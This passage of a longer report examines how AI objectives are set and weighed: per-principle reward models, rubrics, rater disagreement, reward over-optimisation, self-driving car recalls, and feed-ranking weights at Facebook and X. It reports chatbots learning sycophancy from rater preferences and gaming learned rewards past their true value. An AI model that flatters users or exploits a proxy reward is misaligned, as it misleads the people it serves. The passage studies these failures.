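The principles in that work were broad. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) split them into 12 narrower ones, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness, and trained a separate reward model for each. Williams tried seven rules for combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the worst score and the median. All seven beat a single reward model, and the differences between the rules were no larger than noise. However, Williams compared the rules in training only on a small model, GPT-2-medium, and some of the principles were strongly correlated, so the choice of rule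 might matter more where principles conflict sharply.

Williams also fitted the weights to people's choices. Avoiding sycophancy, or flattery, was the only principle with a negative weight, which means that the answers people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o later showed the same problem in a widely used chatbot. A designer can set that weight to zero or make it positive, but the weights will then predict people's choices slightly less well. The designer cannot use the data to decide whether to do so, because the people who made the choices favoured flattery.

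Rubrics are more specific still. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of criteria and defines the reward from them as a weighted combination, in its simplest form

$$r(x, y) = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A mathematics problem with a known solution is the special case of a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining rubrics with checkable solutions worked better in one study than using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right solution.

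People can read and dispute a rubric more easily than a reward model's parameters, but a rubric of this form is a weighted sum, so several minor criteria can outweigh an important one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care and 1 point for each of six minor qualities, such as plain language. An answer with all six qualities and no advice to seek care scores 6, while a blunt answer that gives only the advice scores 5. Adding more 1-point criteria makes the problem worse, even though the weight on urgent care stays the same.

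### When raters disagree

A reward model gives each answer one number even if raters disagree. Suppose ten people compare two answers to a question about fasting. Answer X is short and has no health warning, while answer Y includes one. All ten would give Y 4 points. Six find X slightly better and would give it 5, but the other four have diabetes and consider X dangerous, so they would give it −30. The average is −9 for X and 4 for Y.

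The reward model receives only the choices, and 60% of them favour X. It therefore gives X a reward 0.41 higher than Y's, and the chatbot learns to leave out the warning. If the four raters had given X −3,000, the data would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also prove that the standard method's rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each answer any reward. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others. Adding an answer Z, a long-winded version of Y that everyone likes less than Y, shows the effect of this rule. The six raters prefer X to Y to Z, and the four prefer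 Y to Z to X.

| Answer | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now has the highest reward. Including Z has reversed the result, even though no rater has changed their mind about X and Y and nobody's favourite is Z. The reward model's ranking therefore depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons, which breaks one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

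Raters can exploit this too. If the six who like X falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls to 40% and X wins again with 60%.

The Borda count matches average utility in some cases, for example when raters' disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be an advantage, because a method that fully counted strength could favour a small group with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible rewards for each answer, so that the disagreement is visible. In the jailbreak test, judging answers by the bottom of this range reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested this on reward models and did not train a chatbot with it.

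### Optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model is a proxy, and training a chatbot on it too much can make the answers worse even when the raters agree. Measuring this requires knowing the true reward at every stage, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

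The gold score rose and then fell, as total value did in the earlier example of a recommender system. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, a measure of how far optimisation has changed it. For *best-of-n* sampling, which writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

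$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 5. The researchers chose the first formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

Well-behaved measurement noise alone would not produce this shape. If a proxy is the true reward plus such noise, and the two have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that either the noise is less well behaved or another form of Goodhart's law applies, such as a relationship between proxy and true reward that breaks down at extreme values.

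Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising KL divergence acted like stopping optimisation early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

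The gold model only imitates human raters, so these curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's. Bai and colleagues found a similar divergence with human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a chatbot against one of them. The two reward models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used in training giving the higher scores.

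Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Without one, a developer cannot work out from a dataset's size how far it is safe to optimise.

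### What learning leaves to the designer

Learning from people removes the need to write a formula for considerate driving or a good answer, and it can find many of the weights by fitting them to what people do. The designer still chooses whose behaviour or judgement counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority, but some low-income students may not learn how they could afford college. Recruiting more low-income raters would change the chatbot's objective without changing the loss function.

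The questions put to raters matter as much as who the raters are. Anthropic asked raters to pick the more harmful answer, which taught its early chatbots little about how to decline well. Dai and colleagues asked about safety separately, which let them set a limit on harm. People still have to choose that limit, the weight on imitation and the points in a rubric. Some of the most important trade-offs are now in the instructions to raters and the selection of prompts, so an audit of the reward formula would not find them.

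## The record of self-driving cars on public roads

Companies that run self-driving cars do not publish their loss functions, so the evidence from public roads consists of the cars' behavior, investigators' findings and the companies' statements to regulators. This evidence does not directly show how the software weights or ranks its objectives. If a car drives past a stopped school bus, its software may give too little weight to the law, but the car may also have failed to detect the bus's stop sign or received a wrong answer from a remote worker. Because an incident can have several possible causes, any claim that it came from a trade-off between objectives needs a supporting argument.

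Recall reports help most with that argument. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to describe the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. The manufacturer has an interest in how its description of the defect reads. The remedy is often more informative because it records what the engineers changed.

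### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

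| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer round it |
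| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only after tracking them continuously as a pedestrian.

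Two rules written by Uber's engineers determined what happened in the last 1.2 seconds. The first applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than a set limit. The software then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

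This is a version of the braking problem from the start of the report, with waiting as a third option. Suppose an alarm is real with probability $p$. Waiting adds an average harm $d$ in a real emergency. It also avoids a needless stop, of cost $c_f$, in the share $q$ of false alarms that clear up within the second. Waiting has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,d < (1-p)\,q\,c_f$$

If 1% of alarms are real and 90% of the false ones clear up during the one-second wait, waiting is the better choice as long as the extra harm it causes when an alarm is real, $d$, is less than the harm of about 89 needless stops. A pedestrian's death would be far worse than that. But Uber assumed that the operator would brake during the second, which would make $d$ small. The car did not alert her when the second began, so the assumption held only if she was already watching the road.

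The second rule applied after the one-second period ended. The car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The 12 published rewards with a fixed collision penalty would favour the same behaviour, because hard braking does not reduce the penalty once a crash is certain.

The limit on how quickly braking could increase may have mattered more than the delay. Engineers call this rate of change *jerk* and limit it to keep the ride smooth. Uber's limit was 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the time left before impact. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking as soon as the emergency began would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to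 20. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the braking rules, as the probable cause of the crash. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that comes from monitoring a machine that rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid interference between the radars. The other factors the NTSB listed were the pedestrian's crossing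 outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Early accounts of a crash can be wrong about its causes. Two months after the crash, Streetsblog USA (2018) wrote that the NTSB's first report absolved the operator. She had told investigators that she was looking at the car's display, but her phone records later contradicted this.

Uber's simulation suggests that better recognition would have made the braking rules irrelevant. With software from September 2018, the simulated car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber also stopped holding back braking and reported no increase in false alarms. If that report is accurate, the earlier trade-off between missed obstacles and needless stops came partly from poor recognition, and improving it allowed Uber to do better on both. However, by then Uber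 was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car's stopping distance at that speed is less than a third of its stopping distance at 45 mph, which means that far fewer situations require extreme braking.

The evidence for a trade-off is strong here because Uber told investigators what its rules were and why it had included the delay. The rules removed a last chance to reduce the harm after the software and the operator had both failed for several seconds.

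### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla offered a trade-off between law and delay as a setting. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, the feature let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if

- the driver had enabled it in the settings,
- the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby,
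- visibility was sufficient, and
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The design resembles the constraint method, but obeying the stop sign was not one of the limits. Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020 to a small group of drivers, and by January 2022 the recall covered 53,822 cars. After two meetings with NHTSA, the company agreed to disable the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "there were no safety issues".

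Musk may have been right that each rolling stop carried very little risk, but the benefit was also very small. If a rolling stop saves two seconds, that time is worth about one cent at the prices for time and risk in the earlier example from Knox and colleagues. That would justify an added risk of death of about one in a billion. Even if every recalled car had made a thousand rolling stops, the total would have been only 54 million, far too few to show whether the risk was that low. A regulator that cannot measure the risk has a reason to enforce the law as written.

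The setting also gave the choice only to the driver, who saved time by enabling it, while pedestrians and other drivers at the junction shared the risk.

Disabling the setting did not end the complaints about Tesla's stops. A year later, as Fortune (2023) reported, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the same driving software could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by not coming to a complete stop, and did not always follow speed limits. These examples do not establish the cause, since they are consistent with a deliberate tolerance, a habit learned from human drivers or a failure to detect the sign.

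### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers on more than half a million trips a week, by the company's count. Waymo has said it wants them to be "confidently assertive". A robotaxi that hesitates at every gap holds up the traffic behind it and may never get through a busy junction, so good driving includes some assertiveness. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company issued at least five recalls over cars that failed to stop when they should have or entered areas they should have avoided.

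| Recall | Cars | Behaviour | Explanation in the filing or in reports of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | Avoiding getting in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle |
| May 2026 | More than 3,000 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | The car had detected possible flooding |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway work zones | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
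| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No cause reported |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after a police officer had signalled to stop | The car had lost sight of the officer |

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had pulled out of a side street and passed in front of such a bus.

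In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its engineers had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Some cars stopped correctly for a school bus but then drove on because their software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. With the remedy, the cars no longer put moving out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing.

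This is direct evidence that the software wrongly resolved a conflict between two reasonable objectives. The filing identifies both objectives and which one the remedy puts first, but not whether the engineers had written the software's original ranking as a rule, set a weight, or trained a network that behaved as if it had one.

The feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then judged more often that a waiting car was in the way. Tests of the earlier release could easily have missed the fault in the priorities, because the situation that exposed it rarely or never arose. Better predictions would also have removed the problem, but a car that gives top priority to staying still is safe even when its prediction is wrong.

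Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA was asking whether the fix had worked, Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

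That comparison is weaker than it seems because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, with 12 citations, or six a month, while the period since the update is about a year. Even if the update had reduced the rate to one and a half a month, there would have been 18 citations in a year. The later violations still show that the update did not end the behaviour, so the priority named in the recall was probably not the only cause.

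Some violations may come from cars that fail to recognise the flashing lights or the stop arm, and others from human error. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question about a school bus. Changing the car's priorities would not correct that answer, but engineers still have to decide whether the car should follow the assistant or its own sensors when they disagree. A rule that the car stays still if either one indicates a stopped school bus would prevent some mistakes of this kind, but it would also cause more needless waiting.

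### Work zones and closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), giving a different explanation for each of the two places where they happened.

In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs closing the ramps because they did not recognise the signs, so changing the weights or priorities would not have helped. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo attributed this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the work zone. The remedy addresses both possible causes. It improves recognition, gives work zones a higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that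 it may be in a work zone.

The filing doesn't list the other hazards, but such a ranking could go wrong in slow, crowded traffic beside a coned-off lane. A safety measure based on distance from other vehicles would favour the closed lane because it is empty, but it may be empty because people are working further along it. To keep the car out, a designer has to count the closure itself as a danger, even when the car detects nobody there.

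One passenger's account fits a failure of recognition better. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade says the car sped up during a ride in May through a work zone with signs, lights and police in the distance. Avoiding a hazard would not normally require speeding up, although a passenger can't observe everything the car is responding to.

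Waymo suspended freeway trips after the May incidents and resumed them from 25 June, after it had begun installing the remedy. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered another work zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

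The second incident shows how hard it is to list the objectives in advance. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that people can clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he had no idea what the first one he met was, but stayed behind the police car anyway. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. A program that treats any slow vehicle with a clear road ahead as something to overtake would pass the patrol car, as the Waymo car did. The reports don't establish whether the car failed to recognise the manoeuvre or recognised an emergency vehicle but gave too little priority to staying behind it.

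On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car website's summary of the filing, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or an injury. As of late November the company was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways. The freeway ban is a fixed limit that prevents the error whatever its cause, but passengers lose every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have gone well.

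### A flooded lane and an officer's signal

The cars in the flooding recall did recognise the danger. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane possibly too flooded to drive through. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions that one car had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas.

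A trade-off is a plausible explanation, though Waymo's description of the defect does not mention one. The car's assessment of the water was uncertain, and stopping needlessly on a fast road can cause a crash from behind. Slowing down instead of stopping is a compromise that does little to protect a passenger if the water is deep, because the car still drives into it. This compromise can be a poor choice whether the water is deep or shallow, unless the car uses the extra time to examine the water and stops if necessary.

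The recall over police signals concerns whether a car remembers a signal after it loses sight of the officer. According to AutoSpies, an officer directing traffic by hand on 8 May 2026 signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same event. It records an 8 mph collision in Austin that month, with no reported injuries, in which a Waymo car stopped where police were directing traffic, then went ahead once the crossing traffic had cleared.

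The right action here depended on the officer's earlier signal, which was no longer visible. A Markov reward cannot favour waiting if the car's description of its situation leaves out that signal. Changing the weight on obeying the police would not have helped, because the description no longer contained an instruction to obey. Uber's software had a similar fault when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. In both cases the engineers had to change what the system stored before it could weigh the objectives correctly.

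According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, each of the two November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. The company finished updating the cars' response to hand signals on 6 November.

### What crash rates add

Incidents that attract a recall or a news report are a poor guide to how often a fleet crashes. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injury. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* provides a partial outside check. The newspaper analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

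Showing that the cars are safer than people requires more than a falling rate. It requires a comparison with human drivers on similar roads at similar times, allowing for the minor crashes that people never report. The record is also still too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Waymo's cars had covered a little over 200 million miles when the company published its lessons from them in 2026, so human drivers would have had two or three deaths over the same distance. The difference between that and zero or one death could easily be due to chance. Crashes with less serious injuries are much more common, so they allow a more reliable comparison.

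A self-driving system can have a good crash rate and still have bad priorities in rare situations. The 11 closed-lane incidents that AutoSpies counted took place over 40 days. At the rate Waymo gives, its cars would have made nearly three million trips in that time. That is about one incident for every 260,000 trips, which would hardly change an average over all trips. But most trips never come near a closed freeway lane. A road worker would learn more from the share of closed-lane encounters that went wrong, which nobody has published.

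Crash rates also leave out some of the objectives. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, so they don't affect the crash rate, but in each case the car broke a rule meant to protect people on foot. A company that judged its software by crashes alone would have had no reason to correct either fault until somebody was hurt. Waymo acted before anyone was hurt in both cases, partly because the company, the police and the regulators were also tracking things other than crashes.

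Finally, a crash rate treats errors as independent. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may read it correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too, as when seven entered closed lanes on the same day in May. The shared software also lets the company correct every car within days if it has identified the cause. After the May incidents, Waymo changed how its software recognized work zones and the priority it gave them, but less than five months after freeway trips resumed, its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

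## The record of news feeds, chatbots and AI agents

Some companies behind news feeds and chatbots have disclosed part of what their systems optimise, unlike the companies that run self-driving cars. X has published the weights that rank its feed. Facebook's weights came out in leaked documents, and OpenAI has described in words which rewards it changed before its chatbot began to flatter people. These disclosures are incomplete, but they let outsiders compare the systems' behaviour with their objectives.

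### Ranking posts by predicted reactions

A feed has far more posts to choose from than anyone will read. When someone opens the app, a model estimates how likely that person is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, while the company chooses the weights. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most major platforms rank posts by this kind of predicted engagement.

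Engagement is a proxy for what people want to see. A reply counts as a sign of interest whether the person writing it is grateful or furious.

### Facebook's points for reactions

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, according to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave different points to likes, comments and other interactions. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) and presented it as a way to show people more posts that start conversations.

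Facebook had also decided in 2017 to count an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, as five likes. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* attributes this to a Washington Post report on company documents. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response than a like.

In an invented example, a reader has a 10% chance of liking a calm post about a library and a 1% chance of giving it a heart. A provocative post about crime has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of an angry face. If an emoji is worth the same as a like, the calm post scores 0.11 and the provocative post 0.09. If an emoji is worth five likes, the scores are 0.15 and 0.29, so the provocative post ranks first.

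Some employees expected this, including one quoted in The Week who warned that the weights could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and encourage spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook later changed the points. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of past documents, still gives a like 1 point but gives emoji reactions as little as 0. If an angry face were worth 0, the provocative post in the example would score 0.04 and fall well behind.

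Publishers noticed the effects of MSI too. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on an email in which Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, blamed the change for the success of a divisive post about things white people say. The post received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so it had an interest in complaining. But a publisher that sees such numbers also has a reason to make more divisive posts, and a formula that scores existing posts does not account for that incentive.

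By April 2019, Facebook researchers suspected that something was wrong, according to a report carried by Canal Meio. An undated internal post linked long chains of resharing to misinformation and inflammatory content. It proposed extending a ranking change from civic and health posts to all posts, because the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk. A colleague pointed out that the evidence came only from the United States and asked whether the pattern would hold elsewhere. The planned experiment was to measure misinformation and inflammatory content alongside MSI, which would have shown the team how much of one objective it was giving up for another.

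Drew Pusateri, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that the company had tested several versions of the system before launch and done significant research. He said the goal was still to encourage interactions between family and friends, and that Facebook continually updated the formula.

The leaked documents are direct evidence of the points and of what employees thought at the time. They are weaker evidence of the points' effects, because a publisher's experience or an employee's suspicion is not enough to separate the effect of the formula from changes in what people chose to post. Gizmodo, which published a guide to the documents, describes the view they give as unfiltered but fragmented.

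### X's published weights

In March 2023 Twitter, renamed X that July, published its ranking weights. Narayanan writes that no major platform had done so before. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. In *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, helloai gives about −369 for a report and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. Twitter adjusted the weights often, so it kept them in a file separate from its code. It had already updated them once by the time Narayanan wrote about them.

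X released a much larger body of code in August 2026, again with weights. Social Media Today lists these approximate values:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report the post | −234 |

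*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a software developer's reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will do something. It was therefore a mistake to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude, as some readers did, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are far rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.002, so the like matters about ten times as much.

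Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking a provocative post and a 5% chance of replying to it. Leaving out the other terms, the calm post scores 0.185 and the provocative one 0.695 with the 2023 weights. With the 2026 weights, they score 0.10 and 0.27. The gap is smaller, but the provocative post still ranks first unless the viewer's chance of reporting it exceeds their chance of reporting the calm post by at least 1 in 1,400.

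X adjusts the weighted sum to get the final score. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If one author has several candidate posts, the highest-scoring one keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. X has to account for variety in a later step because the weighted sum scores each post separately, and whether a post adds variety depends on the other posts in the feed.

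These weights are the most direct evidence any of the companies has provided of its objective, but outsiders can't reproduce a feed from them. In 2023, Narayanan noted that Twitter could not release its trained models without violating users' privacy. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X has also withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to keep people from evading them. The company plans further updates, so the values in the table may change.

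### What people thought of the posts

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) examined the effect of engagement ranking on Twitter by comparing users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets, shown in random order.

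The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average tweet in the ranked feed is angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one.

| Users' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
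| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets (all topics) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets (politics) | −0.18 |

The design separates the effect of ranking from people's choice of whom to follow, at least at the time of the survey. The results also show a gap between people's behavior and their stated preferences. Twitter's experiments had found that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the platform, yet users in this study said they wanted the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed less than those in the chronological one.

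One possible remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the user wanted to see tweets like it, and keeping the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feeds. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed might therefore show people fewer opposing views.

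With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, which greatly reduced such hostility without increasing users' exposure to their own side. This priority ordering worked because the coarse scale left many ties.

The simulation was limited to about 20 tweets per user, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. A platform could search beyond such a small set for civil posts from the other side. The users were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

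### Replies and later experiments

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about their values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024 to find which type of engagement was behind the mismatch. Users' values tended to match the posts from accounts they followed but conflict with the posts that ranking amplified. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the conflict appeared mainly in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions.

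The published weights show how such a rare action could have such a large effect. If all the other interactions were likes and the model predicted every rate correctly, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total score with the 2023 weights and about 42% with the 2026 weights. The study was observational, though, and X may have used different weights in 2024. In a related study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the order of the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

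X did not respond to 404 Media, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, posted a reply. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as agreeing that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. He said the problem had since been corrected, and that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. In the code, the increase is only fourfold, because X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other.

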